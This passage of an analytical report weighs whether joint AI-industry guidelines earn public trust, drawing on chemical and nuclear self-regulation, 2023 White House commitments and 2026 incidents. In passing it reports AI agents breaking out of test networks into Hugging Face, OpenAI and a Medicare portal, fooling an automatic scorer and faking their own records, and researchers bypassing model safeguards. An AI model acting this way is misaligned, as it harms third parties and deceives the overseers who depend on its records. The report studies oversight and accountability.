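So far, companies seem to use this power mainly to check who people are. The engineer who complained about Anthropic's process in November mentioned no conditions about containment. Anthropic could extend its containment rules for outside testers to vetted researchers who build offensive agents, and ask them to report near misses and safeguard bypasses.

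The audit shows that researchers can easily avoid such conditions. Besides the nine teams that got around a model's safeguards, about 6% of papers used a model chosen for its weaker safeguards. If an ordinary account is enough to build an attacker, few researchers will apply for a vetted one. Stronger safeguards on ordinary accounts would make vetting more attractive but would also block more defenders.

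Happe and Cito warn that screening users raises questions of fairness. A company might, for example, turn down a researcher whose last paper embarrassed it and give safety as the reason.

Outside experts could reduce that risk by reviewing containment before an experiment, as the Toronto team proposed. If universities, funders, conferences and AI companies all accepted the same review, a team would need only one, and no single company could use containment as a pretext for turning a critic away. A team that skipped the review could lose its grant, its access to the model and its chance of publishing at a leading conference. Somebody would have to pay the reviewers, who would need to work quickly to keep up with new models.

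## Whether joint guidelines earn public trust or only signal it

People may trust a laboratory more or less than its behavior warrants. A careless laboratory may be trusted because it has been lucky so far, and a careful one may lose trust after a competitor's accident. A joint guideline makes laboratories more trustworthy if they change their work to follow it. It can also raise trust without any change in the work, if people see that a laboratory has signed it and assume the laboratory follows it.

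### What people can learn from a signature

Suppose half the firms in an industry are careful, half are careless, and outsiders can't tell which are which. Nine in ten careful firms sign a guideline. If eight in ten careless firms also sign, then out of every 100 firms, 45 careful ones and 40 careless ones have signed. A signatory then has a 53% chance (45 in 85) of being careful, barely better than the 50% people would have assumed without knowing who signed. If only two in ten careless firms sign, the signatories are 45 careful firms and 10 careless ones, and the chance rises to 82%.

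Let p be the share of firms that are careful, a the share of careful firms that sign, and b the share of careless firms that sign. The chance that a signatory is careful is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). A signature is evidence that a firm is careful only if a is larger than b. The table applies the formula to four cases in which half of all firms are careful.

| Careful firms that sign | Careless firms that sign | Chance that a signatory is careful | Chance that a non-signatory is careful |
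|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Everyone has signed |

Careless firms stay off a list of signatories only when signing would burden them more than it burdens careful firms. A public statement of support is almost no burden to either. Opening the laboratory's logs to an inspector takes some staff time at a careful firm, but a careless firm could lose its reputation. Outsiders should therefore check what signing requires before they count the signatories.

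A guideline can also be useful by making the firms that sign it more careful. In the first case, if a quarter of the 40 careless signatories became careful to keep their promise, 55 of the 85 signatories (65%) would be careful. Evidence about a guideline therefore has to cover both which firms sign it and whether they improve afterwards.

### The chemical industry's code

Researchers have studied both questions in the American chemical industry. Its main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

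All the association's members had to adopt the programme, which had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. They set their own targets for cutting waste. Each year they assessed their own progress, and each member's chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, using the figures that factories must report to the US government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

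Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, which resembles the third row of the table. Large and well-known firms were also more likely to belong, perhaps because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test could detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. There was no sign in either comparison that membership sped up improvement.

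King and Lenox describe how a code can act as a "smoke screen". Without a code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences, which are harder to see when every company points to the same code. But they also give reasons to be cautious about their result. Members might have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier by comparison. The whole industry also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the code may have put pressure on firms that had not joined.

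### Later studies of the same programme

Later findings are mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't, they used factors that should affect whether a plant's firm joined but not that plant's pollution. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year.

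The same two economists found the opposite for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched each member plant with a similar plant outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

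This is likely because an explosion damages the company's own plant and workers and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people and get less attention. Happe and Cito's audit found a similar pattern in research on offensive agents, where far more teams protected their own laboratories than guarded against misuse by others. If the comparison holds, a joint guideline would improve containment more than responsible release.

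From 2005 the chemical association required outside certification, which should have made it harder for a careless firm to belong. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. But a certifier can check only what a code specifies, and the original codes specified management practices instead of pollution levels. CREST's planned assurance schemes could have the same weakness if they certify that a firm has a containment procedure without testing whether the barriers hold.

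The industry could fairly say that the early studies described a programme it had since changed. In 2002 its representative told Duke's student newspaper that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later took some credit for the changes. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says effective programmes tend to have pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can negotiate new rules. The last feature is a reason to prefer standing forums to one-off declarations, because a forum can revise a weak code.

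### When investors relaxed

None of these studies surveyed the public about whether the code had changed their opinion of the industry. The nearest measure comes from investors. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, examined how much an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others. This effect grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after Responsible Care began.

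Investors may have relaxed because accidents had become rarer, in which case their trust was partly deserved. The label itself may also have reassured them. Share prices can't separate these explanations, and they reflect investors' concerns about lawsuits and new regulations as well as safety. The result shows that a code can protect its members' reputations even while their pollution record is no better than other firms'.

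Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that codes appear in industries that citizens and governments already regard as unsafe or untrustworthy. Comparing trust in industries with and without codes could therefore make codes look as if they caused the distrust that led to them. To avoid this problem, researchers could describe an AI company to randomly chosen groups of people and ask how far they would trust it. One group would be told that the company had signed a guideline, another would be told nothing about a guideline, and a third would be told that the company had passed an outside inspection. If people trusted the company as much for signing as for being inspected, companies would have little reason to pay for an inspection.

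### Inspection by competitors

The American nuclear industry tried a more demanding form of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman said that each company had become "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at any plant would affect them all.

INPO sends teams that include staff from other nuclear companies to inspect each plant. The inspectors can recognize a badly run reactor, and their ratings affect how much a company pays for insurance, according to slides from the think tank CSIS. A company that resists faces growing pressure, up to a change in its leadership or a shutdown. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority.

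Claims Journal (2010) reports that nuclear reactors ran about 60% of the time after Three Mile Island and more than 90% in later years. Running time is only an indirect measure of safety, and the improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was supervising the same plants. Wolak and Taylor, who compared how nuclear power and finance manage risk, still count INPO's close monitoring and strong incentives among the reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success.

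King and Lenox think the regulator's presence made the difference. INPO has twice given its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The industry also had few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. Even INPO's former chief executive, Ellis, calls self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient" in his slides. When a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman wanted one in addition to strong federal regulation.

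As in the last row of the table, INPO membership doesn't distinguish one company from another, because every American nuclear operator belongs. Only the inspections separate careful operators from careless ones, and INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential. Insurers and the regulator can act on the results, but people living near a reactor can't read them. Senior executives of the member companies also make up INPO's board, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. INPO therefore seems to have made plants more trustworthy without giving the public much direct evidence of it, and people had to rely on the NRC for that evidence.

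The Frontier Model Forum could copy parts of this model. It has only six members, and they have learned that when one laboratory has an accident, all of them face questions. Staff from one company could inspect another's test networks, although this would expose trade secrets, which nuclear operators have less reason to guard. The regulator would be harder to copy, because no agency could close the laboratory of an AI company that ignored its peers.

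### The promises of 2023

AI companies have already made joint promises that outsiders can check, though the terms provided no means of monitoring whether the companies kept them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a model.

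In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had its models tested by outsiders. They gave a company a point for each indicator it met, according to documents it had published by the end of 2024. The 16 companies averaged 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

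A zero means that the company had published no adequate evidence, but it may still have acted. Most of the commitments didn't require publication, and companies have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some signatories did little model development of their own, so the commitment on weights barely applied to them. The scores are therefore a better measure of what the public could know than of what companies did. Even so, the public could confirm only about half of what the 16 signatories had committed to.

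The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. This is consistent with forum membership being associated with keeping promises, although these are also large companies with the staff to write transparency reports. Their scores were a poor guide to containment, since four of the six acknowledged break-ins by their models in 2026. Those four probably ran more dangerous tests than the low scorers did, and they searched for and admitted failures that others may have missed. But nobody could have learned from their 2025 scores whether their test networks were sealed, because none of the eight commitments covered that.

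Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would show they were kept, suit the kind of company that signs, and let the public verify the result. For example, six months after signing, a company might publish a report explaining what it did for each commitment and what it would have done anyway. Comparing the two would help outsiders tell whether the commitments changed the company's behavior.

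### The letter of August 2026

The industry's most prominent joint statement of 2026 was OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter warning that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread within months. It was published on 27 August, the day after OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack. More than 100 organisations signed at first, and more than 150 had signed by early September, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. OpenAI's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, as well as banks, security firms and General Motors.

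The signatories divide the work among four groups:

| Group | What the letter asks of it |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident under way, fix the most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes work |
| Security firms and technology partners | Test defences continuously against the best AI, help operators of essential services and share what they learn about attackers |
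| Governments | Pay for defence where budgets are short, speed up vetted access to AI models and impose costs on attackers |
| Leading AI companies | Provide model access, significant funding, training and practical help, make agents traceable and share good practice in monitoring |

The AI companies that signed have thus accepted obligations as well as assigning them to others. But the text sets no amounts, dates or penalties, so a company that gave a hospital some free credits and one that paid for a year of repairs could both claim to have provided funding. The letter also contains nothing about sealing test networks, watching agents during evaluations or reporting near misses, although its authors had spent the summer dealing with failures of this kind. It is a statement about defending other people's systems from criminals, not a promise about the signatories' own experiments.

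Peterson's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* gives a favourable reading of the letter on behalf of the security firm Sophos. It says the company signed because it believes that openness strengthens the security community and that public and private organisations share responsibility for defence. Also in the letter's favour, it put competitors on record as agreeing that small hospitals and water companies need help they can't afford. It suggests judging security firms by how many organisations they protect, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. A journalist or campaigner could ask the signatories for those figures in a year.

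Sceptics drew attention to who was giving the warning. Engadget's *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter* compares the warning to a horror film in which the threatening call comes from inside the house. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership priority*, points out that the European Union already required the reporting that the companies were requesting. Many signatories also sell security products or AI models, so they would profit if governments followed the letter's advice to fund defence and widen access to such models. The advice may still be sound, but the letter is weak evidence of good faith because it serves their interests.

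To join, an organisation only had to submit its name and have the organisers approve it. A careless company could do this as easily as a careful one, so the signatures probably belong near the first row of the table. People can learn from the letter what the industry wants them to think is urgent, but very little about which of its members run safe laboratories.

### Outsiders at OpenAI

OpenAI did more to show good faith when it let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They describe it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

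The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The company had planned a two-day visit at the end of July, but it invited them back for two more days after they questioned how it had assembled the data. When they reported that the data were still incomplete, it invited them again and supplied far more. By the end they had about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and they had spoken with nine of the company's researchers. To test whether the data were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

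Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers to a test, as earlier public accounts had said. They also found that agents had faked parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, which matters to any laboratory that relies on such records after an accident.

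The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why, and they concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the earlier warnings, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and its plans for repair. The investigators therefore had no mandate to judge the company's conduct, which people would most need to know about before trusting it.

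OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text. The investigators had the right to describe the terms of their work and to state whether anything important was missing. They reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. But OpenAI limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

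METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. It also depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

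OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI writes in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it had engaged the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. METR's researchers had no chance to check OpenAI's account before publication. In comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader thought the method would fail badly in a truly dangerous case. Another replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators return twice when their access proved too narrow.

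A company with a great deal to hide would be less willing to hand over 1,300 unredacted transcripts, so OpenAI's invitation is more informative than a signature. But Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Given the public attention, refusing all outside scrutiny would also have hurt OpenAI. The invitation would have been stronger evidence if OpenAI had committed to it before the accident and somebody else had set its scope. A joint guideline could require both, and could require the scope to include questions about safeguards and ignored alerts.

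### Disclosing what nobody has noticed

A disclosure is also better evidence of good faith if the company might otherwise have kept the incident secret. OpenAI disclosed its role quickly, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI. Anthropic reported attacks that the victims it reached hadn't noticed, so the attacks might have stayed secret if it had said nothing, although Irregular's other customers could have exposed the faulty test. Anthropic's disclosure is therefore the better evidence, even though it came second.

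The Australian case looks worse. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". If OpenAI's staff knew about the breach before September, they withheld it from the people responsible for the data. If they found it only in September, their monitoring failed, as Anthropic's did. Either way, the government heard three months late about a breach by a company that had been praised for its speed in July.

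A company can show good faith in how it treats its own critics, but the evidence about OpenAI is disputed. On 9 October it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

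Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the evidence from the company's investigation. Companies do need rules on confidential information, and an employee can break one while trying to make a system safer. But the dispute matters for trust whoever is right, because OpenAI had itself invited METR in during the summer. Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from employees, and employees who fear dismissal will tell them less. A joint guideline could set out what staff may tell an approved evaluator, and who hears the case when a company thinks an employee has disclosed too much. A secretive company would give up more by signing such a rule than an open one would, so signing would be evidence of a company's openness.

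### Public opinion and who takes part

Americans were sceptical of AI companies well before the break-ins. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 59% of U.S. adults and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Knowing more about the technology therefore doesn't seem to remove the doubt. Among the public, 62% also had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Pew carried out these surveys in 2024 and asked about AI in general, so the results are only a baseline for opinion after the summer of 2026.

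Given these figures, neither companies nor a regulator can easily win trust just by announcing that they are in charge. The figures also don't show that more trust would be a good thing. After the break-ins of 2026, people who distrusted the companies' containment were better informed than those who took it on faith. Raising the number in the next survey is a poor goal for guideline writers, because the easiest way to do it is publicity.

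Science for the People argued at the time of Asilomar that expert meetings decide how much risk other people must bear without asking them. The same criticism can be made of the forums of 2026, since few people outside the industry will know that they can comment on a text like the SAFE draft. If an agent attacks a small business's server during a test, the owner has had no say in whether the test should have been connected to the internet.

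Experts reply that containment is a technical problem and that a vote can't establish whether a barrier will hold. They can add that public discussion of sensitive details would help attackers, and that wide consultation takes time while models improve every few months. These are good reasons to let specialists design the barriers, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how soon a laboratory must warn the people it has harmed, or which experiments are worth the danger to bystanders. Those are judgements about what people owe one another, and the residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made similar ones about recombinant DNA in a few months.

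A forum could include outsiders without holding a public meeting on every draft. The SAFE drafters included Hugging Face, a victim, and a forum could give the same standing to a hospital, an open-source maintainer and a consumer group. King and Lenox suggest that whoever enforces an industry's code should be an "informed outsider", independent enough to be impartial and knowledgeable enough to notice when a firm only appears to comply. Public representatives would also need that knowledge, so the forum would have to pay for their time and for technical advice, and let them see the incident reports that members keep confidential.
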